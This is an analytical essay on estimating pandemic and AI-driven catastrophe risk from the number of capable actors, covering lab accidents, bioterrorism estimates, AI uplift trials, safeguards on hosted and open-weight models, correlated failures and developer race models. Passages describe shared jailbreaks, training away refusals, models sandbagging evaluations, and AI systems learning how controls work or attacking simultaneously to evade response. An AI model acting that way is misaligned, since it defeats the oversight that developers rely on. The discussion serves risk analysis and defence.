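Fouchier was probably right that an unusually careful laboratory is safer than average. But the evidence does not support a figure as low as one in a million, because most of the reduction from 0.2% comes from assumed factors and a questionable reading of a record with no viral infections.

Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) quotes Daniel Rozell's comparison of opposing sides' estimates from the same data. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of causing a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory per year, at least three million times Fouchier's estimate. One person's estimates can also differ widely. In *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017), written for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Klotz recalculated the risk from ten laboratories over ten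 years, mostly with numbers from an assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The chance of a pandemic was 0.0018%, compared with 27% in Klotz and Sylvester's worst case.

### What a record without a catastrophe can show

Fouchier's case rests partly on events that have not happened. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe a rule for judging such evidence. If an event has probability p in each laboratory-year, the chance of seeing none in n laboratory-years is (1 - p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a record with no events is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any p from zero to about 3/n.

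With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, p could be as high as 0.15%. That is not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier was disputing. This limit is too low, because many of those laboratories did not work with viruses or did not operate at BSL-3.

The same rule applies to catastrophes. Suppose that people have been able to cause an engineered pandemic for 20 years and nobody has done so. The yearly hazard could still be as high as 14%, even though there may have been thousands of capable actors throughout. If there were 10,000, the record covers 200,000 actor-years and p is probably below 0.0015%, but multiplying this by 10,000 actors gives about the same yearly hazard. A clean record limits the product Np, and that limit tightens only as more years pass without a catastrophe.

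Growth in N makes the record even less informative. If N had doubled every year, the whole 20 years would contain less exposure than two years at today's N.

A clean record counts against the most alarming estimates. If 180,000 people had each had a one in a million chance per year of ending civilisation, the chance of getting through 20 years would have been under 3%. But a clean record barely helps distinguish between more moderate estimates. With 10,000 actors, the chance of 20 years without disaster is 98% if p is 1 in 10 million and 99.8% if p is 1 in 100 million. Yet the median time until disaster is 693 years for the first value and 6,930 years for the second.

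A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so every surviving observer finds no such disaster in the record, whether the hazard was high or low.

Smaller accidents provide better evidence because they are common enough to count. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study that found 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, of which 69% involved procedural errors by staff. One can estimate how often such accidents happen and multiply by the chance that one grows into a pandemic, but that chance is still hard to estimate. According to Merler and colleagues, the American records from 2004 to 2010 contain 11 infections, none of which spread to anyone else. By the same reasoning as before, the true chance that an infection spreads could be as high as 24%.

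Accident records are also incomplete. Lipsitch and Inglesby say underreporting is normal around the world, partly because many laboratories do not routinely test their workers' blood for signs of past infection. It is even unclear whether any pandemic has begun in a laboratory. Klotz and Sylvester list the 1977 flu pandemic among outbreaks that did, while Fouchier says nobody knows what happened.

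### Guessing how many people would try

Even less data exists on deliberate attacks. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the chance that a lone attacker or very small group causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti puts the number of people able to engineer a suitable virus without extra help from AI at about 89,000 (plausible range 23,000 to 405,000). Righetti also estimates that about 0.3 in a million of those with a doctorate in laboratory biology would try in a given year. The rate is even lower for people with less training.

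Righetti considers the evidence strong on how many people have the relevant education and money, but weak on how many would try. Experts disagree about how many would try, and governments may hold relevant information they don't publish. The overall estimate is a hazard of 0.15% a year, with a range of 0.02% to 1.4%. If the hazard stayed constant, the median time to such an epidemic would be 460 years, with a range of about 50 to 3,500 years.

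Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1% a year, with a range of 0.01% to 1%. Their agreement with the analysis is mildly reassuring, although reviewing it may have kept their estimates close to its numbers.

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) combines accidents and deliberate misuse in one estimate. It starts with Gryphon Scientific's range for the chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic viruses causes a pandemic, which is 0.002% to 0.1% a year. It doubles this range because Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or a median wait of 86 to 4,300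 years.

Other figures are expert opinion. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord later put the risk of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic at about 3% over a century. Sotos's shorter timescales are much more pessimistic, since a median of 100 years means a 50% chance of disaster within a century. If the annual risk were constant, Ord's 3% would mean a 0.03% chance each year and a median of about 2,300 years.

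The median time to disaster is inversely proportional to p, so overestimating p by a factor of ten makes the median ten times too short. The formula is more useful for comparisons in which p cancels out. If the number of capable actors doubles and nothing else changes, the median time halves, whether it was 50 years or 3,500.

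## Who counts as a capable actor, and how AI changes the count

A capable actor must be able to complete every step of an attack, so N is not the number of people who can use an AI model. AI may help a lot with some steps and very little with others, so a model with a billion users might create only a few new capable actors.

### From access to a completed attack

The expected number of successful attacks in a year is

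Np = population × share with access × share who attempt × chance of success.

Success here means completing the attack, although defences such as vaccines might still limit the damage.

Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 5 billion adults and 20% of them have access to a model that could help with an attack. Each year one in 100 million of these people attempts one, and one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. That makes ten attempts a year and an Np of 0.001, or a hazard of about 0.1% a year. If the people who attempt attacks are on average as able as the others with access, one in 10,000 of the billion people with access could succeed, so N is 100,000.

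Ability is a matter of degree. A hundred people who would each succeed 1% of the time add about as much risk as one person who would certainly succeed, if all are equally likely to try. This makes Np easier to determine than N.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. Suppose that somebody who tries has a 10% chance of acquiring the knowledge, then a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of doing the laboratory work correctly and a 10% chance of delivering the weapon. These figures, which are again illustrative, give the one in 10,000 used above. A model that supplied all the knowledge would raise the first figure to 100% and the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 1%. It could raise the hazard further only by helping with the other three steps.

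Open-weight models already do well on the knowledge step. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 answered between 48% and 61% of the questions correctly, and 31% is enough to beat the median expert.

Materials may be a weaker barrier than they appear. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. He notes that no US federal rule requires suppliers to screen their orders.

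Researchers disagree about how much the need for laboratory skill protects us. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. But someone who can do each basic task may still fail at a long sequence of them, and the laboratory trial described below suggests that most beginners do.

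### Developers, users and AI agents

Few organisations can train an advanced model. The 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison come from nine developers, and one stage of Beam's training alone took four weeks on about 10,500 specialised chips. Newcomers can still join, as Reflection AI has just done, and catching up may need much less computing power than leading. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing to train as OpenAI's GPT-5. It came out less than six months later and scored 148 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 150 for GPT-5. (The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.)

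These developers are the N in a release decision, but a calculation about bioterrorism has to count everybody whom a release makes capable.

The number of people who can run an advanced model without safeguards depends first on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The gap on Epoch AI's index has averaged four months since January 2026. The gap in hacking ability is longer. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months as of October 2026.

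There may be hardly any gap in knowledge of virology between the leading models and Beam or GLM-5.2. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a score of about 52% for leading models on a test of practical virology. Reflection AI measured 52% for Beam and 56% for GLM-5.2 on the text-only questions from a recent version of the test. The two sets of questions differ, but human experts scored about the same on both, at 22% and 21%.

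Running costs exclude some people from using the largest models privately. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so anyone who wants to run an altered copy must own or rent a powerful server. But smaller models catch up quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less.

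People who don't need to modify an open-weight model can pay someone else to run it. Tunguz, a technology investor, calculated in July 2026 that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. In an Epoch AI test, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per exploit. Prices this low would stop few people who were serious about an attack.

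Distillation, training one model to imitate another's outputs, could spread capability further. A developer that collects enough answers from a rival's hosted model can train on them without obtaining the model's weights. It is unclear how much this contributes to the short lag between closed and open-weight models, since open-weight developers also do their own research.

A distilled model does not necessarily keep the original's safeguards. Reflection AI used distillation to combine two of its own models, one trained for general capability and one for safety, into Beam. Refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% during this stage, even though the safety model was included to teach safe behaviour.

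AI agents might also recreate tools that developers have withheld. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this that the institute built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. The institute expects agents to improve at the task, which would make withholding a tool less effective.

An AI agent would count as a capable actor only if it could complete every step of an attack without a person directing it. When a person uses an agent to attack, the agent raises that person's chance of success, and counting both would count the same attack twice.

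AI agents can already do some of the digital work. On a DNA design task, three of the 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison succeeded at every attempt, and Beam succeeded in 23 of the 28 attempts it completed. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents could begin to operate specialised biological software. But an agent would still need people or automated equipment to handle living material, so the number of independent AI actors for engineered pandemics is probably zero for now.

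Hacking doesn't require a laboratory, and Amodei notes that AI-led cyberattacks have already happened, including for state-sponsored espionage. The AI wasn't an extra actor in the espionage, because a state was behind it. If AI agents became able to attack independently, counting every running copy would overstate the number of independent actors, because copies of one model would probably fail in the same situations.

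### Skill and the wish to kill

Amodei worries mainly about who the new capable actors would be. He starts from a warning that the computer scientist Bill Joy gave about 25 years earlier. Building nuclear weapons required rare materials and protected information, but Joy expected newer technologies, including genetics, to put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups.

Killing on a large scale takes both ability and motive, and Amodei thinks the same person seldom has both. Someone who could release a plague today is probably a disciplined person with a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a lot to lose. People who want to kill at random usually lack the skill and patience. A capable AI model could guide them through the work over weeks or months and correct their mistakes. They would then be as capable as a virologist but wouldn't have the same reasons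 for restraint.

In the model, newcomers would have a higher p than the people who were already capable. Take the billion people with access from the earlier example, and suppose that only 100,000 of them, the experts, could succeed. If an expert is one-tenth as likely to attack as anyone else, p is one in a billion per year for experts and one in 100 million for the others. Before AI helps anybody, only the experts count toward N, so Np is 0.0001 and the median time to an attack is about 6,900 years.

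Now suppose that AI makes a million of the others capable without changing what anybody wants.

| Who is capable | N | Np per year | Median time to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 6,900 years |
| Experts and a million newcomers with the experts' p | 1.1 million | 0.0011 | 630 years |
| Experts and a million newcomers with ten times the experts' p | 1.1 million | 0.0101 | 69 years |

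In the last row, N is 11 times as large as before, but Np is 101 times as large. Multiplying the old risk by the growth in N would therefore miss most of the increase.

The evidence that skill and motive rarely coincide is mostly anecdotal. Amodei's exceptions include the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years while sending bombs, and Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. The cult Aum Shinrikyo also had the skill to make the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill 14 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995. These cases show that educated people sometimes carry out attacks, but not how often they do so compared with other people.

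By contrast, Righetti's estimates for bioterrorism, described in the previous section, assume that people with less training attempt attacks less often than people with doctorates. The two views may be compatible. People without training may seldom try because they expect to fail, and they might try more often if AI gave them a realistic chance of success. If so, today's attempt rates are a poor guide to p for newcomers.

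Amodei says the best objection is that people who could carry out a biological attack may still choose not to. The attack might infect the attacker. It would be hard to aim at particular people, and it does not fit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. Even with AI, it could take months of work, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience.

Amodei replies that this is flimsy protection because the motive, however rare, "only has to materialize once". Motives can change for any reason or none, and attackers have already used AI models, though not for biology. Ideological terrorists, like the hijackers of 11 September 2001, are often more patient than disturbed loners. Advances in biology might also make selective attacks possible, which would create new motives.

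That last point is the at-least-one formula in words, and it depends on the numbers. If only one in a hundred of the newcomers who want to attack would persist through months of work, the newcomers would add 0.0001 to Np instead of 0.01, and the median time to an attack would be about 3,500 years. The objection could therefore cancel nearly all of the increase that Amodei fears. Nobody has measured how often the wish to attack would survive the effort, so neither the objection nor the reply is conclusive. Amodei sees a serious risk over a few years across millions of people, but does not expect attacks as soon as they become widely possible.

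### What trials with novices have found

Uplift is how much using an AI model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Researchers have measured it mainly with novices in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a large trial in a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Anthropic and Reflection AI have tested how much their own models help novices plan an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares such studies and includes Anthropic's results.

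| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Problems on a computer, taking up to 13 hours | About 17% correct with AI, about 5% without |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Roughly 8 to 10 | Planning how to acquire a biological weapon | 2.53-fold uplift with Claude Opus 4, 1.70-fold with Claude Sonnet 4 |
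| Reflection AI, 2026 | 20 novices | Planning in five hours how to reconstruct the 1918 flu virus | Average score 0.4 with Beam, 6.6 with Kimi K3; no group without AI |

In the laboratory trial, 77 people could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, while 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks.

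The trial could have missed a benefit from AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the control group, and got further through nearly every procedure. After pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A multiplier above about 2.6 therefore looks unlikely for those models and users.

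One explanation is that laboratory work takes manual skill, which written advice cannot teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice also contributed. They studied a task in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

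Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, although better advice would not remove the other causes of failure. AI is also changing faster than researchers can run trials. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that developers launched four leading models during the trial.

AI helped much more on computer-based tasks. Novices with AI were about 17% accurate, compared with about 5% for those without it, a factor of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On questions about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41%, compared with 10% for those without it and 31% for experts. The main exception was a virology design problem for which every participant received the key research paper. The group without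 AI did slightly better on it, 58% to 53%. Omitted instructions and refusals by some models make that result harder to interpret, but it suggests that much of AI's benefit came from finding the right information.

The developers' own trials are harder to interpret. Amodei interprets Anthropic's mid-2025 measurements as showing that AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. But a better plan does not proportionally raise the chance of a completed attack if the attacker still has to make it work in the laboratory.

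Reflection AI concluded from its trial that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help with biological weapons. The trial is too weak to support this conclusion, because it had no group without AI and only ten people used each model. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total, and Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier. But rare successes matter more than the typical result for estimating N, the number of capable actors. If one novice in a thousand could carry out an attack with AI, the median novice would still score zero, but a million novices would include a thousand capable actors.

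*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calls the overall evidence on biological uplift ambiguous and uneven across stages. It also warns that a model that can recognise a trial may deliberately perform worse in it.

### From uplift to the number of attacks

A fivefold increase in success at one stage would not necessarily lead to five times as many attacks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

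Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They defined a major outbreak as one that causes at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of the novices with AI did.

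These answers are consistent with 0.2 percentage points of the risk being unrelated to novices' laboratory skill and the other 0.1 points growing in proportion to it. Five times the skill then gives 0.7%, and ten times gives 1.2%. On this reading, the forecasters attribute most of today's risk to accidents, states and people who are already skilled. The figures are only opinions, but they illustrate how a large uplift could have a modest effect at first and still account for most of the risk later.

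Trials with complete beginners may also miss the people AI helps most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that somebody with basic university training in biology could gain more than a novice, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Such people may already have the basic laboratory skills and need help with only one or two other steps. Amodei thinks models without safeguards may be close to enabling somebody with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, to go through the whole process. If so, the first large increase in N would come from people who are already nearly capable.

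Persistence also affects the count. Participants in the laboratory trial were paid by the hour, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. An attacker may be more determined than a paid participant, but would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the trial provided.

### Why hosted and downloaded models add differently to N

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous answers. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. Anthropic blocked the conversations. If such users already had the skills to cause harm, blocking them would lower p rather than N, by making an attack harder to carry out or easier to detect. Blocking users who could not succeed without the model would keep them out of N.

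Safeguards on hosted models are imperfect. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them. Developers have strengthened some safeguards since then. In mid-2025, Anthropic added a separate classifier for biological weapons, and running it accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of answering users in some models. Amodei calls these classifiers highly robust, but Anthropic has an interest in saying so. No rule requires its competitors to use such classifiers.

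Open-weight models also refuse some requests. In Reflection AI's tests, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biological requests and Muse Glimmer refused 77%, while 10 of the other 11 models refused 36% or less. These refusals may stop a casual user, but a determined one can train them away. Özcan and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. Estimates of how many determined people a downloaded model makes capable should therefore assume that it has no safeguards.

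Suppose a new model could make a million people capable, but safeguards on the hosted version stop 99% of them. N then rises by 10,000. If another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model six months later, N rises by the remaining 990,000.

If a later trial finds more uplift than expected from a hosted model, the developer can reduce the model's effect on N by tightening its safeguards, and METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. Nobody can tighten the safeguards on weights that have already been downloaded. Their effect on N may even grow as hardware gets cheaper, users gain experience and other developers build tools that make the model easier to use.

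One more open-weight model adds little to N, the number of capable actors, if a similar model is already public. Reflection AI relied partly on this reasoning when it rated Beam's biological risk as limited. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the test about human pathogens, but four others were within one percentage point. Beam alone may have added hardly anyone to N, even if the models before it together added many.

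## When actors are not independent

With 1,000 capable actors and an average p of 0.001, the chance of disaster is 63% if the actors are alike and independent. But it can be as low as 0.1% or as high as 100%, depending on how p varies among them and whether they tend to succeed and fail together.

### How p can vary around the same average

Some actors are more dangerous than others, and such differences raise the risk. If ten of the 1,000 actors each have a p of 0.1 and the rest are harmless, the average is still 0.001, but the chance of disaster is 65%. To see why it rises, take two actors whose chances are p + d and p - d. The chance that neither causes the harm is

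(1 - p - d)(1 - p + d) = (1 - p)^2 - d^2,

which is lower than the (1 - p)^2 for two equal actors. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means (AM-GM) extends this to any number of actors. When several positive numbers have a fixed average, their product is largest if they are all equal.

Uncertainty about individual actors does not change the risk, provided that learning about one actor reveals nothing about the others. Suppose each of the 1,000 actors has a 1% chance of having a p of 0.1 and is otherwise harmless. The number of dangerous actors is uncertain, but each actor's chance of causing the harm is 0.001 on average. Because the actors are independent, we can multiply their average chances of not causing it, so the chance that nobody does is again 0.999^1,000.

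Uncertainty about p that all actors share makes the risk lower than the average p would imply. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain kind of attack is feasible, with a p of 0.01 for every actor, and a 90% chance that it is impossible. If it is feasible, 1,000 actors will almost certainly bring it about, so the overall chance of disaster is about 10%. The general result is Jensen's inequality. The chance of no disaster, (1 - p)^N, is a convex function of p, which means that a straight line between two points on its curve lies above the curve. Averaging this chance over the possible values of p therefore gives a higher result than calculating it from the average p.

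| How p varies among 1,000 actors (average 0.001) | Chance that at least one causes the harm |
|---|---|
| Everyone has p = 0.001 | 63% |
| Ten actors have p = 0.1, the rest zero | 65% |
| One actor is certain to cause the harm, the rest never would | 100% |
| Each actor separately has a 1% chance of having p = 0.1, otherwise zero | 63% |
| 10% chance that everyone has p = 0.01, otherwise zero | 10% |
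| 0.1% chance that everyone is certain to cause the harm, otherwise zero | 0.1% |

In the model of how long civilisations last, Sotos remarks that any spread of p around its average shortens survival, so a uniform p is the best case. This is true when actors really differ, as in Sotos's example of a single actor with a p of 1. But the remark is about probability distributions for p, and it is false if the uncertainty is shared. Sotos argues from the fact that the exponent in (1 - p)^(Ny) is positive, but an exponent above 1 makes the curve bend upwards, so shared uncertainty lengthens survival. If 1,000 actors each have a p of 0.001 per year, the median time to disaster is about eight months. If there is instead a 90% chance that the disaster is impossible, it will probably never happen.

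Separate uncertainty about each actor's chance of attacking doesn't change the risk over a single year, and it lowers the risk over several years. Suppose each of the 1,000 actors has a 0.1% chance of being someone who will certainly attack this year, and is otherwise harmless forever. The risk of disaster is 63% this year and zero afterwards. If every actor instead had a 0.1% chance of attacking each year, the risk of disaster within ten years would be above 99.9%.

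Real differences in p between actors matter little unless a few actors have a very high p. Sotos counts one superintelligent AI as many ordinary actors. Counting dangerous actors this way works well as long as no p exceeds about 0.1. For the ten actors in the table, it gives 63% instead of the correct 65%.

Sotos also imagines that 2,755 people and families, roughly the number with at least $1 billion, could each pay for a civilisation-ending plague. If each has a one in a million chance per year of doing so, the median time to disaster is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15% chance per year, the median falls to 4.2 years. Nearly all of this drop comes from the higher average risk, because spreading the same total risk evenly over all 2,755 would give a median of 4.5 years.

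Much of the uncertainty about bioterrorism is shared, since nobody knows how feasible an attack is or how often people would try. Righetti's range for the yearly hazard runs from 0.02% to 1.4%. If those two values were equally likely, the chance of a major epidemic within a century would be 39%. Averaging the two hazards before applying the formula would give 51%, which is too high.

### One model, one safeguard, one supplier

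AI can give many actors the same strengths and weaknesses. People who follow one model's instructions will all fail if those instructions contain a serious mistake, and many of them may succeed once a new version corrects it. Some participants in the laboratory trial described in the previous section failed because of bad advice that newer models no longer give. An improved model can therefore raise p for all its users at once.

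Safeguards can also fail for everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a hosted model each year. If each independently has a 0.1% chance of completing an attack, there is one attack a year on average and a 63% chance of at least one. Suppose instead that they all depend on the same jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. Each year there is a 1% chance that a working jailbreak exists, and if one does, each person has a 10% chance of completing an attack. The average is still one attack a year, but about 99 years in 100 have no attacks and the other has about 100.

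If a single attack could end civilisation, the shared jailbreak is the much safer case, with a yearly risk of 1% instead of 63%. If each attack starts a separate epidemic, the expected number of epidemics is the same in both cases, but 100 at once could overwhelm hospitals and vaccine makers that might have coped with one a year.

Dependence has to be strong to reduce the risk much. Suppose half of each person's 0.1% chance comes from a flaw that would let everybody succeed and the other half from independent causes. The chance of at least one attack is then 39%, nearly all of it from the independent half.

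These comparisons hold the average p fixed, but in practice a shared safeguard may raise it. Suppose each of the 1,000 people has a 0.1% chance of finding a way past the safeguard. The chance that at least one person gets past is 63%, whether or not those who succeed share their method. If they keep it to themselves, one person gets past on average. If they post it online and it works for everyone, the average rises to 632.

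*Safety Cases* describes a similar danger among AI systems. A jailbroken system could pass the jailbreak to others, spreading it like a computer virus. This would be most dangerous if the affected systems behaved normally for a while, because developers would see no sign of it. The paper suggests monitoring communication between systems, quarantining any that misbehave and making sure that they do not all have the same weaknesses. This last measure makes the systems less likely to fail all together but creates more ways for at least one to fail, so it is most useful when people can contain a single failure.

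DNA suppliers face the same trade-off. Suppose 38 suppliers use different screening methods, and each independently catches a dangerous order 90% of the time. Somebody who tries all 38 has a 98% chance of finding one that will fill the order. If all the suppliers use the same screening software, the chance is only 10%, because they all catch the same orders. But a buyer who discovers a flaw in that software can order from any of them.

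### When a failed attempt closes access

Attempts stop being independent when people respond to the ones that fail. The buyer who tries 38 suppliers succeeds so often only because the refusals have no consequences. If the first supplier to refuse also reported the order to the police, the buyer might not get to try another.

Suppose attackers use a hosted model one at a time, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Half of the failures alert the developer, who then closes access for everyone. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.1, closes access with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and otherwise goes unnoticed, also with probability 0.45. A second attempt happens only if the first went unnoticed, and a third only if the first two did. The total chance of success is

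0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + ...) = 0.1/(1 - 0.45) = 18%.

| Attackers prepared to try | Failures have no effect | Half of failures close access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.5% |
| 5 | 41% | 17.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 18.2% |
| 100 | above 99.9% | 18.2% |

However many people are prepared to attack, the risk never exceeds 18.2%, because access will probably close before most of them get a turn. *Safety Cases* gives the general formula for AI systems that might themselves attempt a catastrophe:

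P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)].

The limit depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It would be 53% if the developer noticed one failure in ten, and 10% if it noticed every failure.

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. *Safety Cases* points out that an AI system that fails without being caught may learn how the controls work and do better next time. If the chance of success rose by ten percentage points after every unnoticed failure, the total risk in the example would be 28%. The paper proposes letting the system practise several times in a test before measuring how often it succeeds.

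The limit also depends on attempts coming one at a time, which is less likely when there are many actors. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt during a year and the developer needs a week to close access after noticing a failure. About 19 more attempts happen in that week, raising the total risk from 18% to about 89%. A fast response therefore matters more as N grows. *Safety Cases* warns that AI systems could attack simultaneously so that one succeeds before anyone can respond.

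No one can close access to a model once people have downloaded it. If nothing else changes, the risk then follows the middle column of the table and reaches 99% after 44 attempts. Governments could still respond, for instance by making DNA suppliers screen orders more strictly. That would lower p for everyone who needs synthetic DNA, whichever model they use, but it would probably take longer than switching off a hosted model.

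### Races between developers

The number of actors can affect p. Developers who compete to build a powerful AI system first may neglect safety, and more so when they have more rivals. If so, the at-least-one formula with a fixed p understates how much risk an extra competitor adds. Two developers with a p of 5% each produce a 9.8% chance of disaster. Three more developers with the same p would raise that chance to 23%, but if the extra competition pushed every developer's p to 10%, it would be 41%.

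In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) isolate the effect of competition by assuming that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. Extra teams therefore affect the risk only if they change p.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its system causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. When μ is larger, winning depends more on capability and less on cutting safety. A successful system is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 - e to every other team, where e measures the enmity between them. A disaster is worth 0 to every team.

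Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth s × e, so the team gains xse/μ. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n, so it loses x/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), and the chance of disaster is then

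1 - μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least en. More teams increase the risk because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

What the teams know also matters. The table applies the paper's formulas to an enmity of 0.5, meaning that a team values a rival's success half as much as its own.

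| What each team knows | Skill matters less (μ = 1): 2 teams | Skill matters less: 5 teams | Skill matters more (μ = 5): 2 teams | Skill matters more: 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

Extra teams make the race safer when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues still consider merging teams more useful than dividing them, because dividing helps only in very specific situations.

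*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which some teams follow safety rules and others do not. Unsafe teams move faster, so one of them wins whenever at least one takes part, which is more likely in a larger group. If each team has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance that an unsafe team wins is 19% with two teams and 65% with ten. The at-least-one formula thus applies even when only the winner can cause harm, because the most reckless team wins the race, much as the most optimistic actor is the one who acts in the unilateralist's curse.

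More recent models let developers choose how fast to go. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

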